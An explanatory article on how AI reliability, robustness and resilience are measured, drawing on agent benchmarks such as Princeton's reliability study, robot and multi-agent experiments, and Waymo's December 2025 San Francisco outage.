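A model can have a higher robustness score than another and still complete far fewer tasks when conditions change. The score is the ratio of a model's accuracy under changed conditions to its accuracy under normal conditions. On a set of airline customer service tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model, released in March 2024, a score of 0.98, and Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives the much newer model 0.92. But Claude 3 Haiku completed only 20.5% of the tasks under normal conditions, while GPT-5.2 completed 60.3%. Multiplying each accuracy by its ratio gives roughly 20% and 56% under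 changed conditions. The ratio should always appear with the two accuracies it comes from.

A second kind of score is a system's accuracy on the group of cases it handles worst. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues made this a training objective in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (2020). *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) shows why the score is useful, using programs that detect fake news on the Chinese social network Weibo. One program averaged 88.65%, but its accuracy was 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science news. Two others had almost the same average, 91.58% and 91.63%, but their accuracy on their worst topics differed by 2.7 points.

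Worst-group accuracy has two weaknesses. The lowest of several noisy scores tends to be low by chance. If a program is 90% accurate on each of nine topics and testers try 50 cases per topic, the lowest of the nine scores will average about 83%. The measure also covers only the groups that testers labeled, so it can't reveal a failure on a topic missing from the list.

### Effective robustness and "accuracy on the line"

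The third score, effective robustness, is based on the observation that models with higher ordinary accuracy usually do better on shifted data too. The early evidence came from image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Models scored lower on the new set, but those with better original scores still tended to do better. On a graph of ordinary accuracy against accuracy on shifted data, the models lie close to a line. Miller, Taori and colleagues gave this pattern its usual name in 2021 with *Accuracy on the Line*.

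A model on the line has done as well on the shifted data as its ordinary score predicts. Effective robustness is the distance above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line for some shift is 1.2 × ordinary accuracy − 29, in percentage points. A model with 90% ordinary accuracy should then get 79% on the shifted data, and if it does, its effective robustness is zero. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy should get 67%, and if it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 5 points. The first model is still the better one to use on the shifted data, but the second is more interesting to a researcher because something in its design or training helped specifically with the shift.

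*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) reports that language models that do better on data like their training data are also likely to do better on other data. Two unfamiliar test sets may therefore rank models in the same order only because some models are better at everything. To account for this, the researchers subtract the part of each test result that performance on familiar data predicts, then check whether the remainders rise and fall together.

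The line is little help in distinguishing models whose ordinary scores are nearly equal. For example, the six speech models that Ginjala and colleagues trained scored almost the same on familiar recordings but very differently on another dataset. The pattern also does not extend to every ability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) examined how well 56 image classifiers could help detect inputs unlike their training data, a different task from classifying such inputs correctly. Up to an ordinary accuracy of about 76%, more accurate models tended to be better at detection (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Above that level, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

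A model can also rise above the line because the "shifted" test data resemble something in its training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and that CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, scores highly on these benchmarks without further training. The study suggests that the benchmarks may be too easy for large models, possibly because the models' training data already include similar material.

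### Twelve measures for agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow the airline's rules when it changes bookings or pays refunds. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used only the 26 verified ones. Removing the faulty tasks visibly changed the confidence scores, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

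Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. They changed the format of data and tools, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". They also injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

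The results are from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public dashboard. The last column below shows the lowest and highest scores among the 15 models, averaged over the two benchmarks. The best possible score on every measure is 1.

| Dimension | Measure | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that solve a task | 0.55–0.87 |
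| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
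| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded tasks ÷ normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
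| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule | 0.39–0.88 |

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and discrimination is how well its confidence scores separate the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate the difference with two agents that review code. One always reports 70% confidence, while the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong.

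Suppose both are right 70% of the time. The first agent is then perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which reviews to check. The second agent's calibration score is only 0.875, because its answers at 95% confidence are always right and those at 30% are always wrong. Its discrimination is perfect, though, so a user can tell exactly which reviews to distrust. The Brier score reflects both properties and is better for the second agent, at 0.97 compared with 0.79. These scores don't show whether an agent can use such signals to decline a task.

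### Two agents with the same accuracy

The outcome consistency formula shows most clearly what accuracy leaves out. Two agents can both have 80% accuracy even if one always solves the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt.

For Agent A, p is 1 on some tasks and 0 on the others. In both cases (2p − 1)² is 1, so the agent's consistency is 1. For Agent B, p is 0.8 on every task:

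(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

If each agent attempts every task five times, Agent A succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, and Agent B does so on about 33% (0.8⁵). Agent A's owner can identify the 20% of tasks it always fails and give them to someone else. Agent B's owner can't do this, because Agent B is equally likely to fail on any task.

The figure of 0.36 assumes a very large number of runs. With only five runs, the observed success rates scatter around 0.8, and squaring turns some of that scatter into apparent consistency, so Agent B would average about 0.49. For the same reason, an agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2 instead of 0. This matters when comparing studies that used different numbers of runs.

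Princeton has already corrected the measure once. The original formula scored a task zero whenever an agent succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so four successes in five counted the same as three. Under that formula, Agent B would have averaged about 0.33. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. The ranges in the table use the corrected formula.

The measure is higher when runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. An agent that fails every task has a consistency of 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. High consistency also isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues mention brainstorming tools, which would be of little use if they produced the same ideas every time.

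### What the 15 models showed

Overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the two years of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, shows a similar contrast, with consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. One explanation from Rabanser and colleagues is that τ-bench limits the actions an agent can take, whereas an agent searching the web for an answer can take many routes and go wrong in many ways.

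Comparing reliability with accuracy requires some care because the two scales behave differently. Across the 15 models, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, partly because of how the reliability score is constructed. The least accurate model has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it fails so regularly. Robustness is measured as a ratio, so a weak model can score well on it too. Weak models therefore start with a high reliability score and have less room to improve, which makes the separate measures better evidence than the average.

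Most models had low outcome consistency, meaning that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Some variation remains even then, for instance from rounding when many calculations run in parallel. People often use higher temperatures, so the study may overestimate consistency. Across attempts, the agents were more consistent in the types of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

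Injected faults made little difference. Twelve of the 15 models scored 0.95 or more, so the test hardly separates them. The faults may also have been milder than the 20% suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around the agent retries a failed call up to three times, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent then sees a failure in only

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

or about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no failure at all in about two runs out of three. If the experiments worked this way, the high scores show that agents can complete tasks when tools fail occasionally, and give little information about a serious outage. Changes of format also had little effect on most models, but Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a small part of what happens in practice.

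Rewording the task had a larger effect. The lowest score was 0.76, so that model lost about a quarter of its successes when the same requests were phrased more casually. Most of the leading models handled rewording on τ-bench, but several of the 15 lost much more on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few possible actions, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can start the wrong web search, and every later step then builds on the mistake.

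Newer models, especially Anthropic's, are clearly better calibrated, meaning they estimate more accurately how often they succeed. Discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks they will fail, improved on τ-bench but stayed about the same or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate of the 15 models, at 80.0%, had a discrimination score of only 0.54, where random confidence scores would get 0.5.

### Why safety is outside the average

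Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score but leave it out of overall reliability:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a broken rule × average severity of those cases)

Severity is 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The reason given for leaving safety out of the average is that serious harm is rare, and an average hides rare events. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks and otherwise follows every rule would have a safety score of 0.99. If its consistency, robustness and predictability were all 0.80, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to 0.85, and the agent would look more reliable despite the catastrophes.

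The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so that a good score elsewhere can't compensate for a bad safety score. Keeping the safety score separate only solves part of the problem, since it is itself an average. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks also scores 0.99. Evaluators therefore have to read the two parts of the score separately and look at the worst cases. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The severity of failures is also a reason to set separate requirements for an agent's conduct.

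### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues think reliability still needs separate measures, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. They accept that a perfect model would make these measures unnecessary, since a model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence.

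How close to perfect a model must be to perform reliably depends on how its failures are spread across tasks. If its average accuracy is a and its runs are independent, the share of tasks it solves in all of k runs lies between aᵏ and a. The share is aᵏ when every task is equally uncertain, as for Agent B, and a when the model always solves the same tasks, as for Agent A.

| Accuracy | Solved in all of 5 runs | Solved in all of 1,000 runs |
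|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33–80% | 0–80% |
| 99% | 95–99% | 0–99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5–99.9% | 37–99.9% |

An accuracy of 99% is nearly enough for somebody who needs five good results, but even 99.9% leaves a wide range of possible outcomes for a company that runs the same process a thousand times. These figures also apply only if conditions stay the same. A model that solves every benchmark task may still fail when users phrase the tasks differently. Accuracy alone is therefore enough only if the model is perfect under all the conditions it will meet, which already requires robustness.

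Some results support the objection for simple, well-defined work. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted facts from component datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 checks in every repeat. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller model, passed 23, 19 and 15 across repeats.

Results differ for harder tasks and newer models than those in the Princeton study. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) had agents carry out each business process 20 times. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested financial audits over eight runs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped 544 questions into families of four similar questions. To pass under their strictest score, a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

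| Test | Model | Success on one run | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability*, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| *FinancialAuditBench*, 8 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 answers | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first pair is close to the imaginary Agents A and B. Their accuracy is almost the same, but GPT-6 Astra succeeds every time on nearly twice as many tasks. Its consistency depended on the kind of task, however. On the business processes it kept about 80% of its one-run success rate over 20 runs. On the audits it kept only about 30% over eight, slightly behind GLM-5.2, which is much less accurate on a single run. Users therefore can't assume that a model's consistency on one kind of task will hold on another.

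The software around a model also affects its reliability. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in two harnesses, the programs that give a model tools and a loop in which to act. In one, the model had a 96.5% chance of solving an engineering problem at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of solving it all three times. In the other, its chance of solving the problem all three times was slightly higher, at 78.8%, but its chance of solving it at least once was lower.

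In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. However, GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on only 9. Somebody who can check several attempts and keep the best should prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while somebody who has to rely on a single attempt may prefer GPT-6 Astra. The two standards also gave different results in *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on sequences of requests to other software. The models' scores for succeeding at least once in five runs were within seven points of each other, but their scores for succeeding in all five were spread over 44 points.

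Among the newest models, the objection is strongest on the easy questions. GPT-6.2 Astra is both the most accurate and the most reliable of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues compared. If its errors were random, it would have answered correctly all 16 times in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). The actual figure is 92.4%, because it mostly fails on the same few questions every time. Even so, small differences between models grow quickly over repeated answers. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single answer and 29.4 points behind on all 16.

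Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a set of earlier models had failed, so these figures do not describe everyday use. They do show that a failure can depend on small details. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced only 11 failures.

Letting a model reason for longer, a common way to make it more capable, improved reliability more on some kinds of questions than on others. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for answering a whole family of questions correctly every time rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-based questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about pictures.

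## Resilience: keeping essential functions and recovering

When a hospital loses mains power, its emergency generators may supply the operating theatres but not the canteen. The hospital is resilient if its essential work continues and the rest returns within a reasonable time, even though it can't carry on as before and so isn't robust to the power cut. AI systems can also face disruptions too severe for normal performance. In these cases, a robustness score doesn't measure which functions survived or how long recovery took.

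### Where the idea came from

Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), an article from a German research institute that works on safe AI, traces the word to a fifteenth-century legal term. Francis Bacon later used it for a body's ability to return to its original state after a force has acted on it. The ecologist C. S. Holling gave it another meaning in 1973, when he distinguished resilience from stability. An insect population may be unstable, rising and crashing from year to year, but the species can still persist through shocks. Fraunhofer's example is an ant colony that moves to a new habitat and survives by changing its structure and behaviour rather than returning to the way it lived before.

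Jean-Claude Laprie brought the idea of resilience into dependable computing, which studies how far people can justifiably trust a computer system. In 2008 he defined it as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", including changes that nobody could have foreseen. A system that performs well only under the conditions its designers listed therefore does not meet his definition.

Resilience engineering, a related field, studies how people, organisations and technical systems cope with surprises. In 2015, David Woods, one of its founders, grouped the technical uses of the word "resilience" into four categories. The table applies these categories to an imaginary company whose robots deliver parcels in a city where it sometimes snows.

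| Sense | Meaning | Delivery robots in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returning to normal after a disruption | The robots stop during a storm and work normally the next day |
| Robustness | Withstanding a disruption | The robots deliver in light snow as well as on dry days |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching beyond the limits of the design instead of collapsing | In deeper snow than anyone planned for, the robots keep delivering medicines on the cleared streets |
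| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt to new surprises over the long run | The company keeps coping for years as the weather, the streets and the rules change |

A company can be resilient in one sense but not another. If its robots stop in every snowfall and restart the next morning, it rebounds reliably but never gets better at operating in snow.

### Whether robustness is part of resilience

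*Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines several definitions of resilience published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under this combined definition, a resilient system prepares for disruptions, then withstands and adapts to them while keeping its essential capabilities, if necessary in a degraded state. It then recovers its full capabilities soon enough for its mission. The disruptions can be known or unknown, and can include deliberate attacks.

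Fraunhofer IKS defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". It describes robustness as doing the same things a little more rigorously, but says resilience concerns changes that make the old behaviour inadequate, so the system has to adapt.

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about simple cases. The flight program, for example, looks up database fields by name, so it gives the same answers after somebody reorders the columns. Withstanding that change counts towards resilience under NIST's definition, but shows only robustness under Fraunhofer's because the program has not adapted.

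The NIST and Fraunhofer definitions also differ on recovery. NIST's definition requires full capabilities to return, but an ant colony that now lives differently, and perhaps less well, could satisfy Fraunhofer's without returning to its earlier state. The definitions also differ on what is essential to preserve, since Fraunhofer puts safety first and NIST's wording leaves the choice to whoever sets the mission.

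Other researchers are also divided on whether robustness is part of resilience. *Resilience and Resilient Systems of Artificial Intelligence* (Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues, 2023) treats robustness as one part of resilience, together with detecting disturbances, degrading gracefully, recovering quickly and improving afterwards. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness and resilience as separate challenges in certifying machine learning for aircraft, trains and cars. It treats resilience as the only challenge that requires looking at the whole system and not just the learned component.

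Moskalenko and colleagues found that some studies used "resilience" to mean only robustness to attacks, some measured how well a system absorbs a disturbance but not how it recovers, and one compared only recovery rates. A buyer who reads that a product is resilient therefore doesn't know which property was tested. It is safer to treat robustness and resilience as separate properties and measure both.

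### The performance curve

Engineers often measure resilience by plotting performance against time. The curve is level before the disruption, then drops, and may climb back. They summarise it by the depth of the drop, the time to recover, and the total output lost, which is the area between the normal level and the actual curve.

lost output = sum over time of (normal performance − actual performance)

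Suppose two systems each process 100 units an hour, and the same disruption hits both. System A falls to 40 units an hour and recovers steadily over 10 hours. Its shortfall shrinks from 60 units an hour to zero, so it loses ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 units in total. System B falls only to 80 but never recovers, so it loses 20 units every hour.

| Hours since the disruption | Units lost by A | Units lost by B |
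|---|---|---|
| 5 | 225 | 100 |
| 10 | 300 | 200 |
| 15 | 300 | 300 |
| 24 | 300 | 480 |
| 168 (one week) | 300 | 3,360 |

B looks more resilient than A if measurement stops before hour 15, but less resilient if it continues for longer. A is working faster than B after 6 hours and 40 minutes, but it needs until hour 15 to make up for its worse start. Neither ranking is wrong, because an emergency service that expects each disruption to last an afternoon may reasonably prefer B, while a factory may prefer A.

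Requiring a minimum level can change the ranking again. If users need at least 60 units an hour, A falls short for the first 3 hours and 20 minutes, while B never does, however long the measurement lasts.

The area also gives every unit equal weight. Suppose 30 of the 100 hourly units are urgent. If A handles urgent units first, it completes all of them even at its lowest point of 40 units an hour. If B drops units at random, it loses about six urgent ones an hour, so its urgent output never fully recovers.

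A's behaviour in this example is graceful degradation, which means giving up less important functions to protect the essential ones. Moskalenko and colleagues describe how designers can prepare for it with an ordered set of reduced states, each an acceptable compromise. A translation service might first stop translating images, then switch to a smaller model, and finally serve only hospitals. Somebody has to decide the order beforehand, and readers can't tell from a performance curve for total output whether that order was sensible.

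### Robots that finish the same tasks at different costs

Tests that inject faults into agents' tools, such as Princeton's, usually compare only how many tasks the agents complete. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) examines how agents behave during the tasks. For the paper, researchers in China and Singapore tested ten methods for controlling a simulated household robot with a language model. The robot attempted 400 tasks, such as finding an object and carrying it to another room, while the researchers moved objects, reworded instructions and made conditions harder.

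They based three measures on Woods's senses of resilience. Recovery cost covers rebound. It runs from the step at which the robot leaves the normal course of a task to the step at which its progress is acceptable again:

recovery cost = sum of (time taken ÷ normal time × excess effort) ÷ normal work remaining

Excess effort includes extra planning and movement, and any accumulated risk or delay. Because of the division at the end, a long detour counts for more when the task was nearly finished.

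Stability sensitivity, which measures robustness, is the largest change in the course of a task relative to the size of the disturbance that caused it, so lower is better. Stress capacity, which measures graceful extensibility, is the highest stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the robot still meets minimum requirements for progress, recovery, stability and safety. The researchers left out sustained adaptability because it is hard to observe within a single task.

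| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Stability sensitivity | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

The success rates of Reflexion and CoPAL differ by half a point, which is well within the margin of error, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times CoPAL's. In a kitchen, that could mean a robot opens the same cupboard repeatedly before it finds the cup. However, CoPAL took about 10% more simulated steps overall than Reflexion.

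ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of the ten methods but failed more than 60% of tasks, so recovery cost is meaningful only alongside the success rate. No method came first on every measure. InnerMono was the most stable, while AgentEvolver had a fairly low recovery cost but the lowest stress capacity.

Attempts to improve one measure often worsened another. Giving a robot hints for recovering from errors cut its recovery cost by 43% but lowered its task completion under stress from 0.887 to 0.819. A change that stopped a robot from waiting endlessly in hard conditions raised completion from 0.833 to 0.917 but also raised recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. A developer therefore has to know which kind of disruption matters most before trying to make a robot more resilient.

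The scores depend partly on another language model, which rated the robot's progress, its efficiency and whether its actions made sense. The researchers calculated stability from these ratings, and stress capacity depends on stability, so both would be distorted if the model misjudged certain behaviour. Recovery cost comes mainly from logs of time and actions, so the 4.8-fold difference in that measure is the more reliable result. The researchers ran all the tests in simulation and leave tests on physical robots to future work.

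### People and language models in a shared orchard

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) applied the performance curve to groups. Players in a video game collect apples from six trees. Apples grow back faster when more remain on the tree, and a tree disappears for good once a player takes its last apple. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back.

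The researchers added two kinds of disruption. A computer-controlled player picked apples greedily throughout, and one to three times per game, each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing. Groups of people and groups of agents running GPT-4 played all nine combinations of frequency and probability, with and without the chance to talk. The agents carried lessons from one game to the next by answering 20 questions after each game.

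The score compares four indicators with a baseline that has no disruption: apples left, trees left, how equally the players share, and how long they wait between apples. For each indicator, it is an average over time:

score = (time before disruption + time falling × average level while falling + time recovering × average level while recovering) ÷ total time

A level of 1 equals the baseline. (The published formula uses areas in place of the two averages, but only averages give an undisturbed group the intended score of 1.) The time before the disruption counts as perfect, so including it raises the score. System A would score 0.80 if measured over 15 hours from the start of its disruption, but 0.90 if the measurement also included 15 normal hours beforehand.

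The researchers then combined the four indicators with a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the worst one. Three indicators at 1 and one at 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.81 but a harmonic mean of 0.57. A group that loses all its trees therefore scores low even if its members share equally.

People kept high scores even in the hardest games, and talking helped them only a little. The agents' scores fell sharply as disruptions increased. Talking helped the agents a good deal, but they still scored lower than people and typically used up all the apples and trees by the end. The researchers invited only people to play a version that was four times as long and had slower apple regrowth, because the agents' orchards had collapsed within the original length. People who could talk scored above 0.79 in every version of the long game, plausibly because they left the last apple on the tree.

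The comparison is a flawed measure of resilience. All groups shared one baseline, so a group that manages the orchard badly on an ordinary day also gets a low resilience score, and the gap between people and agents reflects everyday skill as well as recovery. People also saw the game on a screen, while the agents worked from a written summary of their surroundings. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the agents' limitations may extend beyond GPT-4, but they tested only that model. Because GPT-4 dates from 2023, the result is poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

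### Driverless cars in a power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that, by the company's own comparison, its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in San Francisco. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that presented such figures alongside the disruption the cars cause for emergency services.

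The clearest example came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
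| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that blocks a fire crew; ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble than at any other time that day |

The company resumed service on Sunday afternoon, according to Fortune (2025).

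Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Together they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. The figure of over 1,500 stalled cars in some accounts is actually the number of stops. After 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on. Waymo told KQED that its own crews or tow trucks had retrieved cars 62 times and that emergency workers had moved two, whereas SFMTA found records of at least four cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

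The injury record hardly reflects an evening like this, because a car stopped in a junction seldom hurts anyone directly and crash statistics do not include patients left waiting for an ambulance. The cars can have a good injury record and still have failed in the power cut, since the two concern different functions.

A performance curve for the whole fleet could also hide the failure. Each stoppage lasted over two minutes, so the fleet lost at least 53 car-hours in total. Waymo has claimed confidentiality for the exact durations, but if they averaged ten minutes, the loss would be about 266 car-hours. The 829 cars could have spent up to 9,100 hours on the road that day, so the fleet would have lost only about 3% of its capacity, not counting the suspension. But for an ambulance driver, the essential function was keeping the street clear, and on one street that function was completely lost.

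### Whether the car, the remote staff or the service failed

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions during that Saturday's outage. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The outage caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited in traffic for an answer.

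Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this did not look like a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. The Voice of San Francisco's account of the city's hearing fits his explanation. The cars managed well early in the outage and ran into trouble in the evening, as requests accumulated.

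The design of the car still contributed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discusses the stable state that a self-driving car should reach when it can't continue, such as parking at the kerb, and argues that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. On the usual scale of automation, a Level 4 car must reach this state by itself, while a Level 3 car may rely on a person. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs in Level 3. Some of the requests for help may also have been unnecessary. Waymo told the regulator that, without reviewing each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed help to proceed.

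The remote staff probably struggled because the requests came at the same time. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be plenty when cars need help at different times, but even a modest overload can cause long waits that continue after the surge has ended. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team can answer 600 requests an hour. Waits are short when 500 arrive each hour, but at 700 the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After three hours, 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes half an hour to reach the front. If demand then returns to 500, the team needs another three hours to clear the backlog.

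The order of the requests matters too. Smith noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first. He suggests this is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent and not as part of a larger system.

The evidence suggests that the service, rather than the individual car, failed to be resilient. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. The same rule became a problem when the fleet was large and the outage widespread. Stopping to request confirmation is a sensible fallback for one car, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block traffic across a city. Waymo also decided when to suspend the service, and Koopman thinks it should have done so as soon as the cars had trouble. Its emergency phone line failed too. San Francisco's dispatchers called it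 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

Suspending the service didn't quickly clear the streets. Reports of stuck cars peaked in the two hours afterwards, partly because cars that stop taking passengers still have to get out of the way. Reports also arrive with a delay, so the number of stuck cars may have peaked earlier.

### Learning from one disruption and meeting another

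Recovery in the broad sense includes coping better next time. There had been a warning six months earlier, on 8 June 2025. SFMTA states that dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line five times that day without an effective response, and that the company addressed the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

After the power cut, Waymo also added a way to tell its whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, the company gave its hotline staff more training and began to prioritise problems by urgency. At the hearing in March 2026, though, it declined to say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic.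 One member of the city's Board of Supervisors told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate day to day but not for disasters.

The next large disruption in San Francisco had a different cause. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 News, 2026) reports that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the celebrations of 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events. A fix for dark traffic lights is of limited use when the problem is holiday crowds. In Woods's terms, the company had improved its rebound from power cuts, but that improvement does not yet amount to sustained adaptability.

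On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, mentions repeated incidents of this kind and a video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

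Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, and it then stopped them in every market. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

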